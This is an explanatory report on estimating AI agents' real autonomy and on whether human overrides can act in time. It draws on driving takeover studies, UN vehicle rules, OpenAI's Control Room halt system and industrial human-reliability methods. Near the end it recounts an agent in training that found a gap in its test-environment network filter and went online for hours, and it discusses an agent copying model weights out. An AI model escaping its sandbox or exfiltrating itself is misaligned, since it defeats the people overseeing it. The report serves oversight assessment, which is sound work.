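*A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) outlines a way to estimate a system's autonomy from its visible actions once it is running. According to the paper, existing measures apply only while engineers are designing or testing a system. An organisation that runs its own system can usually make a better estimate because it has the logs.

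In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The shop describes it as a system with a human approver because a manager must approve any refund over £200. In one month, the agent handles 5,000 refunds and sends 100 to the manager, who opens the details of 40 and clicks "approve" on the other 60 without reading them.

| What to observe | What the specification states | What happens in practice |
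|---|---|---|
| Permissions and reach | The agent pays refunds | Its account can also change customers' bank details |
| Actions between human contacts | Nothing | 50 refunds on average, and 300 on the busiest night |
| Share of actions reviewed | A manager approves large refunds | The manager reads 40 of the 5,000 |
| When it hands back control | For large refunds and unclear requests | For large refunds only |
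| Changes after updates | Nothing | A new model settles unclear requests itself |

An agent's permissions and the systems it can reach limit how much harm it can do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator. It is very autonomous but almost harmless. The shop's agent is more dangerous than its job description suggests because its account allows it to do more than pay refunds. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) therefore scores autonomy separately from an agent's authority to act, the systems it can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions.

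The longest run of actions between human contacts matters more than the average run. If a fault appears just after the manager goes home on the busiest night, the agent could pay out 300 refunds of up to £200 each, for a total of up to £60,000, before anyone looks. Over an average run of 50 refunds, it could pay out up to £10,000.

The share of actions reviewed should count only the reviews that someone carried out. The manager approves all 100 large refunds but reads only 40, so a person checks 0.8% of the month's refunds. An assessor could estimate this share from how long each request stayed open, or by planting a few obviously wrong refunds and counting how many the manager stops. Planted errors are the better test, because the manager could open a request without understanding it.

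The conditions for handing back control need testing too. An instruction to ask before "consequential" actions works only if the agent can recognize such actions, and Feng and colleagues list recognizing them among the unsolved problems of level 4. The tester has to give the agent cases where it should stop and ask, then count how often it does.

Finally, these measurements go out of date. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse if the agent's model, tools or surroundings changed, because a new tool can create situations where nobody has tested whether the agent asks for help. Minor updates could get a quicker review.

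They also suggest a way to test which level an agent belongs at. The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the tester repeats the tasks while giving approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent reaches that rate. The least help that works determines the level. This could take five rounds. The test measures how much help the agent needs to do its job, which may be less than it needs to do the job safely. For example, an agent that completes every refund without help might still pay some to the wrong person.

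### What Anthropic measured

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measures how much autonomy people give agents in ordinary use. Some of the data comes from Claude Code, an agent that writes software, whose sessions Anthropic can follow from beginning to end. The rest is a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on Claude.

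Anthropic timed each "turn" in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. An assessor who looked only at the median would miss these turns, in which the agent does the most unsupervised work, and would conclude that people supervise it closely.

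The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users were probably also trusting the tool more and giving it harder work. Time is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model does more in 45 minutes.

Users also changed how they supervised as they gained experience. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action (in the loop) to watching and stepping in when needed (on the loop).

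That interpretation is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how good these supervisors are, because it leaves out the times they should have stepped in but didn't. Many interruptions also had little to do with preventing harm. In about 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone.

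Claude also returned control to users on its own by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

The wider sample of agents looks reassuring on average:

- 80% of actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.
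- 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Still, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions, and these averages don't show how many of those a person checked. Humans were also involved in a smaller share of actions on highly complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%).

Claude itself made these classifications, and when Anthropic checked them, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The company therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits. But some customers may review an agent's work later, in ways Anthropic can't see. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the output before using it, so the results may not carry over to medicine or finance.

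Anthropic concludes that an agent's autonomy in practice depends on the model, the user and the product together, so testing the agent before release cannot fully establish it. It also argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action. Anthropic sells these agents and has an interest in that conclusion, but many experienced users in its data do stop approving actions individually when they have the choice. The data ends in early 2026, and Anthropic expected the patterns to shift. In its own internal use, the average number of human interventions per session had already fallen from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

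### When the label is too low or too high

Standing permissions are a common reason a system is more autonomous than its label suggests. A user who clicks "always allow" for one kind of command approves every later command of that kind without seeing it. The maker can still truthfully describe the user as an approver because the product has an approval step.

Feng and colleagues point out that safety tests can miss the risk from approvals that users give without reading. Suppose a company classifies an agent as dangerous if it can earn money alone. A level 5 agent that can do so fails the test, while a level 4 agent that needs one click from a user passes, even though the two are about equally risky if users always click.

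When an agent acts quickly, even a diligent supervisor may be unable to check most of what it does. Suppose an agent takes an action every five seconds for 45 minutes, for a total of 540 actions. A supervisor who needs 30 seconds to check each one would need four and a half hours to check them all, and could check only 90, or one in six, while the agent is working.

A system can also be less autonomous than its label suggests. A driverless taxi may still depend on remote staff whenever it meets confusing roadworks. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) explains that SAE added terms for this kind of remote support when it updated its levels. If the taxi asks for help every few miles, an assessor should count those requests as human contacts, as with the refund agent.

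A system with less real autonomy isn't necessarily less risky. The taxi's safety depends partly on remote staff, whom its passengers never see. If the phone network fails or too many taxis call at once, a taxi that was supposed to operate without human help may have to wait for assistance.

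## What an override must achieve, and how much time it has

To judge whether people can intervene in time, an assessor has to compare how long an override takes with how much time is left before harm occurs. A driverless taxi that has stopped at confusing roadworks can wait for its remote staff, but if it is drifting towards a barrier at speed, they have to override it early enough to prevent the crash.

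### The stages of an override

An override has five stages. Someone must notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do, and act. The system must then reach a safe state, in which it can be left alone without causing harm. A car, for example, is in a safe state once it is parked off the road, not when the driver first touches the brake.

All five stages must fit into the time available, which runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the moment when nothing can prevent the harm any more:

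**time to notice + understand + decide + act + reach a safe state < time available**

Suppose a chemical reactor begins to overheat, and its vessel will burst 12 minutes after the first abnormal temperature reading unless the contents cool first.

| Stage | What happens | Minutes | What can lengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The operator sees the alarm | 2 | Wandering attention, or dozens of other alarms |
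| Understand | The operator works out that a cooling pump has failed | 3 | Displays that show readings but not their cause |
| Decide | The operator phones a manager for permission to stop production | 5 | No authority to act alone |
| Act | The operator opens an emergency cooling valve | 1 | Distant controls or a slow communication link |
| Reach a safe state | The reactor cools | 3 | The physics of the process |

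The override takes 14 minutes, so the vessel bursts even though the operator made no mistake. A faster valve would save a minute at most, which is not enough. If the operator had the authority to stop production and needed only one minute to decide, the override would take 10 minutes and succeed. A sensor that detected the fault three minutes earlier would also work, by extending the time available from 12 minutes to 15.

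Because of communication delay, remote operators see the picture late and their commands reach the system late. A one-second delay each way adds two seconds to the response, during which a car on a motorway travels about 60 metres.

The authority to override AI systems is still unsettled. Several American lawmakers want AI "kill switches", but Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains unclear who would use one, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. If people have to settle those questions during an incident, they have less time to intervene.

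The length of each stage also varies from one occasion to the next. An override that takes 10 minutes on average will sometimes take 13, so an assessor needs to know about the slow cases as well as the average.

### Kinds of intervention

How much harm people can still prevent depends on when they intervene and what they do. Suppose the online shop's refund agent starts paying the wrong customers and would make 300 wrong payments overnight if nobody intervened.

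| Intervention | What a person does | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Refuses a payment before the agent sends it | All the harm from that payment |
| Interruption | Pauses the agent after 40 wrong payments | The other 260 |
| Takeover | Pauses the agent and handles the refunds by hand | The other 260, plus the harm of leaving customers unpaid |
| Shutdown | Switches the agent off | The other 260, but customers who are owed money have to wait |
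| Reversal | Asks the bank or the customers to return the money | Lasting loss, if the money comes back |

Reversal works for an account that someone can reopen, but not for a secret that strangers have read.

A veto is the only one of these that can completely prevent an irreversible action, but the person using it has the least evidence of a mistake. The manager has to spot a wrong refund before anyone complains. By the time the manager interrupts, 40 refunds have gone to the wrong customers, and some of the customers who were owed the money may have phoned to ask about it.

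Taking over from an autonomous system requires more knowledge than interrupting it or shutting it down. Anyone can pause the system, but the person taking over has to know how to do the job and where the system left off.

A delay can let people veto a harm that they could otherwise only reverse. If the shop held every refund for an hour before sending it, the manager could cancel a wrong one without asking anybody for the money back. The hold has to be long enough for someone to read the request and cancel it, so ten seconds is too short if the request takes thirty seconds to read.

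### When stopping is dangerous

A stop button helps a person intervene, but the system must still reach a safe state afterwards. Whether and how it can do so varies widely.

An aircraft in flight has no safe way to stop. Its safe state is on the ground, which may be an hour away over an ocean. Switching off the autopilot therefore starts a takeover, in which the pilots have to fly the aircraft themselves. They may have to do so while dealing with the original fault, as the crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft did when software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

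A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway risks being hit by the traffic behind. The safe state is usually stopped on the hard shoulder or beyond it, and getting there means crossing other lanes. If the fault has affected the steering or the sensors, the car may be unable to cross them.

The safe state of an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, depends on the drug. If the pump is delivering too much morphine, a nurse should stop it. If it is delivering a drug that maintains the blood pressure of a patient in shock, stopping it could make the pressure collapse within minutes, so the nurse may need to correct the dose or connect a second pump instead. Stopping the pump also doesn't remove the drug already in the body, though some drugs, including morphine, have an antidote.

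A person can easily stop an AI agent after it has sent a payment, but stopping it doesn't return the money. Getting the money back depends on a bank and the recipient.

Engineers often specify how a person overrides an autonomous system separately from the safe state it should then enter. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements for teams of people and robots from 14 sources, including NASA and aviation standards. They put emergency human control in a category about authority, and a robot's ability to enter a safe mode after a failure in a category about safety. A manufacturer could meet the requirement for emergency control by adding a button, without working out what the robot should do when someone presses it.

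*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares AI shutdown mechanisms with the safety systems that halt processes at refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. Plant engineers choose in advance which valves should open and which should close, so that the stopped plant is safe. The comparison holds for an AI agent only if someone has also planned how to stop it safely. Otherwise, stopping an agent halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in neither.

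### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants, in which drivers took back control from automation at SAE Level 2 or above. Takeover time ran from the warning, or from the critical event if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It includes the time drivers take to notice, understand, decide and start to act, but not the time the car then needs to reach a safe state.

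The average was 2.72 seconds across 520 measurements, each the average for a group of drivers. These group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so its members had little reason to hurry.

Drivers generally took longer to take over when they had more time, averaging 2.25 seconds in very urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a driver's ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so, since a driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking the wheel. A slow takeover in a calm situation is therefore weak evidence that the driver would be slow in an emergency.

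Other activities also made a difference, and so did the type of warning. Comparing conditions within the same study, Zhang and colleagues found these average effects:

- Holding a device, such as a phone or tablet, added 1.33 seconds.
- Reading or watching something without holding it added 0.29 seconds.
- Having closed eyes added 1.19 seconds.
- A warning by sound or vibration saved 1.41 seconds compared with a purely visual one.
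- Having already taken over once in the experiment saved 1 second.

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of warning come from five or fewer studies each. Tasks that occupied only the driver's hearing or thinking made no significant difference. The long delay from handheld devices may come from moving the arms back to the wheel. In an experiment by some of the same researchers, this took longer than perceiving and processing the warning. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent, and suggest that a mounted display may be safer.

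Practice is one reason to distrust the average, because most of the studies tested the same people several times, whereas a driver with reliable automation might go months without an urgent takeover. The averages also leave out participants who never responded, although they are the people an assessor most needs to count. Only five of the studies took place in real cars. Nearly all the others used simulators, where people may respond more slowly because they know a crash can't hurt them.

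Studies disagree about how traffic affects takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took about half a second longer to take over when other vehicles were around, possibly because they needed to look before steering. But *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links heavier traffic with shorter takeover times. Traffic may make a situation feel both more urgent and more complicated, so the result could depend on which effect is stronger in a given experiment.

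### Hands on the wheel and good control

A driver can take over quickly but badly. Many of the studies counted a takeover as soon as the driver had turned the steering wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A startled driver who jerks the wheel towards the next lane would meet this threshold. Similarly, a sensor in the steering wheel can detect that the driver's hands are back on it, but not whether the driver has seen a lorry ahead.

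In several experiments in the meta-analysis, drivers who had little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but hazardously, braking or steering severely. The shortest takeover times can therefore come from some of the most dangerous takeovers. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to report the quality of takeovers as well as their speed, using measures such as how close the car came to a collision and how violently it braked or swerved.

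Zhang and colleagues summarize a 2015 review, which found that drivers given more time took over more slowly but better. According to that review, anything under seven seconds is too little for a fully distracted driver. According to a 2017 review, ten seconds is adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to derive a safe figure from their own data because crashes depend on rare extremes, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and averages give little information about those.

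### An example at 30 metres per second

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 150 metres during a five-second takeover. Firm braking on a dry road then slows it by about 6 metres per second every second, so stopping takes another 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 metres.

Suppose a broken-down lorry is blocking the lane, and the car warns its driver 200 metres before reaching it. The car stays at a constant speed until the driver brakes. Drivers in the meta-analysis took an average of 2.54 seconds to respond when they were not holding a device and 3.61 seconds when they were.

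| Driver | Takeover time | Distance before braking | Distance to a full stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no handheld device | 2.54 s | 76 m | 151 m | Stops 49 m short |
| Average, handheld device | 3.61 s | 108 m | 183 m | Stops 17 m short |
| Slower driver | 5 s | 150 m | 225 m | Hits the lorry at about 62 km/h |

The driver has to start braking within (200 − 75) ÷ 30 ≈ 4.2 seconds. Both average drivers manage this, but every group includes people slower than its average, and being less than a second late leads to a serious crash. An assessor therefore can't use averages alone to judge whether the warning comes early enough. If the car's sensors could detect the lorry from 300 metres, the driver would have 7.5 seconds, and even the slower driver would stop with 75 metres to spare. Zhang and colleagues would rather give drivers more time, through longer-range sensors or cars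 that warn each other, than try to make drivers react faster.

### The UN rules

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which can drive a car on motorways while the driver attends to something else. When the driver must take over, the system issues a request and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the car stops itself in a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, but it can start at once after a severe failure.

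At 30 metres per second, the car travels 300 metres in those ten seconds. The regulation's target for the manoeuvre is braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping at that rate takes a further 7.5 seconds and 112.5 metres. The car therefore needs 17.5 seconds and more than 400 metres to stop without help from its driver.

Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover in the experiments, and matches the time considered adequate in the 2017 review. It suits foreseeable events, such as the end of the motorway. It is too long when a lorry is 200 metres ahead, because the car would reach it in under seven seconds, so the system has to brake by itself when a collision is imminent. The regulation also covers drivers who never respond. The car should then stop instead of crashing, although it may stop in a live lane.

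In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved a broader regulation, the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers will need a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The final changes before approval included amendments to the fallback requirements, which cover what happens when the system can no longer drive normally (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced*).

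The rules the forum approved are not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the underlying treaty six months to object to "draft" Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027. Regulation 157 remains in use, and the Council of the EU listed it among the existing regulations that the forum might amend at the same June session.

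For a car with nobody at the wheel, the manufacturer has to show that the car can reach a safe state by itself or with help from remote staff. If it relies on remote staff, it has to take their delays into account instead of a driver's takeover time.

### A 35-second halt

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has built an override for a whole organisation. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A job is a piece of research work that runs a model, such as a training run or a test of an agent. The system, which OpenAI describes in *Control Room*, also halts output if it breaks down itself.

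According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the monitoring software or a person sends the job's identity to Control Room. The next time the job asks a model for output, the computers running the model check whether it still has permission, and refuse if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because those computers keep a temporary copy of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. The system covers all research on the company's most advanced models. Public services such as ChatGPT run on a separate architecture with its own shutdown procedures.

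An override that takes 35 seconds is fast enough to limit harms that build up over minutes or hours. For example, an agent copying a one-terabyte model to an outside computer at 125 megabytes a second would need more than two hours, and in 35 seconds it could send less than half a percent of the model. The override would also cut off most of an agent's slow search for weaknesses in a company network.

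The halt is too slow to prevent harm that takes only a single action. An agent can send a payment, delete a database or publish a password in under a second. An agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more actions in the 35 seconds before the halt took effect. A car at 30 metres per second travels more than a kilometre in that time.

The 35 seconds also start only after a person or program orders the halt. An incident on 20 September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, shows how long the steps before that order can take. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an agent in training found a gap in the network filter around its test environment and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training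 run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

The agent was therefore online for roughly 2 hours and 42 minutes. If the employee had acknowledged the alert and immediately ordered a halt that took 35 seconds to complete, the agent would have been online for about 16 minutes, nearly all of it spent noticing the problem. An instant halt would have saved only another half minute.

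OpenAI has since also limited how long staff can take to decide. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, the company halts the process, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. With the same 12-minute delay before the alert, an agent could still be online for about 43 minutes. OpenAI's rule differs from level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer goes ahead if the human doesn't decide in time. If the monitoring software detects a problem, it can also pause a job without waiting for a person.

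Halting a model's output does not necessarily halt what the model has already started. If an agent has started a program on another computer, that program may keep running after the agent is halted, and someone still has to find it.

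## Estimating how often the human will fail

People who have enough time to override a system may still fail to do so. Chemical plants, fuel depots and nuclear power stations have relied on operators for decades, and their engineers have developed ways to estimate how often operators will fail. One is to use a standard figure if the operator's task meets certain conditions. Another is to start from a basic error rate and adjust it for time pressure, stress and other circumstances.

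### When a person counts as a safeguard

Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, treats safeguards as a series of barriers between a fault and an accident. An analyst estimates how many times a year the fault occurs, then multiplies that number by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand. A person answering an alarm can be one of these safeguards.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) explains how Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies this rule to people. HSE gives no credit for an operator who uses a valve or pump belonging to another safeguard, relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm, or has other demands on their time. The operator must also be able to detect the problem, work out what to do and do it. The company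 needs documents to prove all of this.

The operator also has to respond fast enough. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, recommend allowing the operator no more than half the time the process takes to reach the accident. They also recommend that this allowance exceed five minutes if the operator can respond from the control room, or ten if someone has to go out into the plant. The ten-minute override that just saves a reactor due to burst after 12 minutes would earn no credit, because the operator would be allowed only six minutes.

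Finally, the company has to test the operator's response. Bridges and colleagues, who are safety consultants, note that some organisations claim credit for an operator because they have a written procedure and a training programme. They reject this because nobody would accept a valve as reliable based on its paperwork alone.

### One in ten, or one in a hundred

According to HSE's guidance on control systems, an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten. A company that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps monitoring them, may be able to reduce this to one in a hundred, but HSE does not expect anything better.

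These figures cover the operator but not the alarm, which can also fail. If each fails one time in ten, independently, the two together work 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the times they are needed and fail the other 19%. HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) therefore limits the two together. For an ordinary alarm and its operator, assessors cannot assume a combined failure probability below 0.1, however reliable one part may be, and should assume a higher one if the operator would be under time pressure.

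A failure probability of 0.1 reduces risk by a factor of ten. In HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, any alarm credited with more than that counts as a safety system in its own right, with the operator as one of its components. HSE's guidance adds these requirements, most of them from a guide by the industry association EEMUA, now in its fourth edition:

- The alarm must be independent of the process control system and of other alarms, unless those are safety systems too.
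- It must look different from other alarms, have the highest priority and stay in view for as long as it is active.
- The operator must have a simple written response that is always the same, and training in it.
- The company must state the workload and performance it expects of the operator, and verify them.
- A specialist must estimate the chance of error in observing the alarm, diagnosing the problem, planning the response and carrying it out.

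Even an alarm credited with a factor of ten or less needs periodic testing and control over changes, according to HSE's guidance for inspectors.

Experts disagree about how far below one in ten the operator's assumed failure rate should go. Engineers sort safety systems into safety integrity levels, where level 1 means failing between one time in ten and one in a hundred, and level 2 means failing between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. HSE's control systems guidance allows either level for an alarm with an operator, but its 2009 guidance rules out level 2. The 2009 position fits the arithmetic better, because if the operator alone fails at least one time in a hundred, the alarm's own failures can only make the total worse. Bridges and colleagues are more pessimistic, and put the limit for diagnosing and answering a critical alarm at about one failure in ten "or a little better",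 even at a plant with excellent working conditions.

All these figures assume that the operator can pick out the alarm. Before a 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, alarms appeared faster than operators could respond, and most of the plant's 2,040 alarms had "high" priority. After the explosion, the UK's Health and Safety Executive recommended that "ultimate plant safety should not rely on operator response" to a control system alarm, as quoted in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

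### A worked example

Suppose a fuel depot fills a tank once a week, and the worker who sets up the transfer opens the wrong valve one time in a hundred. HSE uses these figures in an example, which gives 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 errors a year. Suppose also that the tank's level gauge sticks once every ten years, and that each wrong valve or stuck gauge would make a tank overflow unless something stopped it.

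The depot has two safeguards. The first is a colleague in the control room who responds to a high-level alarm. It fails one time in ten, counting failures of the alarm itself. The second is an automatic cut-off with its own sensor, which fails one time in a hundred. The company will tolerate one overflow every 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year.

| Cause | Times per year | Overflows per year if the alarm has its own sensor | Overflows per year if the alarm uses the tank gauge |
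|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong valve | 0.52 | 0.52 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00052 | 0.52 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00052 |
| Stuck gauge | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 |
| Total | | 0.00062 | 0.00152 |

If the alarm has its own sensor, the tank overflows about once in 1,600 years, which meets the target. If the alarm takes its reading from the gauge, it still helps when someone opens the wrong valve, but it doesn't sound when the gauge sticks. The operator's probability of failure when the gauge sticks is then 1, which raises the overall overflow rate to about once in 660 years. An analyst who overlooked the shared gauge would wrongly conclude that the depot met its target.

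The credit for the wrong valve depends on a different person answering the alarm. Bridges and colleagues give an operator no credit for correcting their own mistake, because the fatigue or confusion that caused it may persist. Even two people can make the same mistake if one relies on the other.

### The gauge at Buncefield

In the early hours of 11 December 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank stuck while the tank was filling at the Buncefield depot, north of London. *Buncefield*, the official report by the COMAH Competent Authority, explains that three alarms depended on that gauge, so none of them sounded. The control room supervisor relied on alarms and did not realize the tank was close to overflowing. A separate switch should have stopped the filling automatically, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in place.

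Petrol began to spill about two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. The vapour exploded shortly after 6 a.m. and injured more than 40 people. The supervisor had ample time for an override, but nothing prompted one, so better training in how to answer the alarms would not have helped. The gauge had been sticking intermittently since August, so an analyst who assumed one failure every ten years would have been far too optimistic about that gauge.

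HSE later had its laboratory review 15 LOPA studies of fuel tanks. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) found that analysts usually took the 0.1 figure for operator failure from an international standard, without evidence that it applied to their site. Many studies failed to show that their safeguards were independent, and the same level sensor or controller was often part of more than one safeguard. Only one study tested how much its conclusion would change if an assumption was wrong.

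### SPAR-H

Human reliability analysis estimates error rates from the conditions in which people work. One widely used method is SPAR-H, which Gertman and colleagues set out in a 2005 manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis, meaning working out what is wrong and what to do, and 0.001 for action, such as turning the correct switch.

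The analyst then rates eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and how well the organisation runs its work. Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 for normal conditions, higher for bad ones and lower for good ones. A highly experienced operator, for instance, gets 0.5.

Suppose the depot's operator has barely enough time to diagnose an alarm (a multiplier of 10), is under extreme stress because of a nearby danger (5), and faces a moderately complex problem (2). The other five conditions are normal. The combined multiplier is 10 × 5 × 2 = 100, so simple multiplication gives 0.01 × 100 = 1, or certain failure. One more bad condition would push the result above 1, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more conditions are bad, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction:

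**probability of error = (base × multiplier) ÷ (base × (multiplier − 1) + 1)**

For diagnosis, this gives (0.01 × 100) ÷ (0.01 × 99 + 1) = 1 ÷ 1.99, or about 0.50, so the operator would misdiagnose the problem about half the time. If the same conditions apply to the action, its probability of error is 0.1 ÷ 1.099, or about 0.09. SPAR-H adds the two probabilities, for a total of about 0.59.

In normal conditions the total would be 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011, close to the best that HSE thinks achievable, so an analyst who rates everything "normal" is making an ambitious claim. Bridges and colleagues think a site very rarely deserves a 1 for every condition.

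If the depot's operator fails 59% of the time instead of 10%, and the alarm has a separate sensor, the tank overflows 0.62 × 0.59 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0037 times a year. That is about once in 270 years, far more often than the company's target allows.

### Where the multipliers come from

The calculation looks more exact than its inputs justify. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, acknowledge that the manual does not clearly explain where the multipliers came from. They traced most of the multipliers to an older method for nuclear plants, whose figures rest heavily on expert judgement. The analyst must also judge, for example, whether an operator's stress is "high" (a multiplier of 2) or "extreme" (5), a choice that can more than double the estimate.

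Applying a multiplier for each condition also treats the conditions as independent, but they often occur together. Having barely enough time makes people stressed, so an analyst who applies the multipliers for both time and stress may count part of the same problem twice. *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers* (Takao, Takeda and Kitada, 2022) studied this effect in SPAR-H.

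It is also unclear how well nuclear figures apply elsewhere. According to one set that Bridges and colleagues cite, control room staff have a 90% chance of diagnosing a problem correctly if they have ten minutes and a 99% chance if they have 40. Those staff work with detailed procedures, and US rules require yearly tests of how they handle abnormal events. A shop manager supervising a refund agent has probably never practised handling a failure.

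Chambers makes a more practical objection, that estimating how often people will make errors can distract engineers from preventing them. For example, the time engineers spend arguing over whether to rate a display 2 or 10 might be better used to fix it.

### The case for using the numbers anyway

A safety calculation has to assume something about the operator, even if it leaves them out. An analyst who puts the probability of human error at 0.1 without analysis has still made a judgement, but nobody can see the reasons for it. With SPAR-H, a reviewer can at least challenge each rating, and the largest multipliers point to what the company should fix first. Chambers, Wilday and Turner criticize careless use of error rates but encourage analysts who apply a suitable method properly to include them.

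Companies can also check estimated failure rates against what their own operators do. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills covering 12 alarms at plants belonging to three companies. In each drill, someone handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, usually with little warning, and timed the response. No operator failed, and average response times ranged from two to seven minutes, depending on the alarm, when operators had at least ten minutes to respond.

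This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks. Four of the alarms had only five drills each, and operators who failed one time in ten would still pass five drills in a row 59% of the time. Pooling all 98 drills gives a much stronger result, since a true failure rate above about 3% would probably have produced at least one failure, but this assumes the alarms are equally hard to answer. The card also alerted the operator to the alarm, so the drills did not test whether operators would notice it among dozens of others. They also did not test whether operators would stay calm in a real emergency.

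Bridges and colleagues have also adapted SPAR-H for chemical plants, adding a factor for how often operators practise. An operator who practises a response once a year, in otherwise normal conditions, has a failure probability of about 0.02. If the operator is slightly tired (×2) and has to coordinate with colleagues without a standard way of passing on messages (×3), the probability rises to about 0.13. That is too high for the response to receive any credit, although Bridges and colleagues describe both conditions as normal in the industry.

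The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, estimates the chance that people run out of time separately from the chance that they make a mistake when they have enough time, rather than using one multiplier to cover both. How to combine the various conditions is still a research question, and the NRC paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to examine the basis for IDHEAS-ECA's approach.

### Errors that nobody has seen before

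AI systems create a harder problem, because LOPA credits a person only for a response planned in advance. Bridges and colleagues give no credit if the operator has to diagnose a novel fault. An AI agent can fail in ways its developers never listed, and may leave no sign that anything is wrong. A wrong refund, for example, can look like a correct one. In its guidance, HSE already treats a learning system in direct control of a chemical process as "novel" and asks for a separate assessment of its risks.

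HSE's figures for operators also come from guidance about alarms, which are rare on a well-run plant and have a known meaning. A person who approves thousands of an agent's requests has a different task, and no alarm marks the few harmful requests. HSE gives little weight to informal checks, so an assessor following its approach would not credit a manager's occasional checks of the agent's work.

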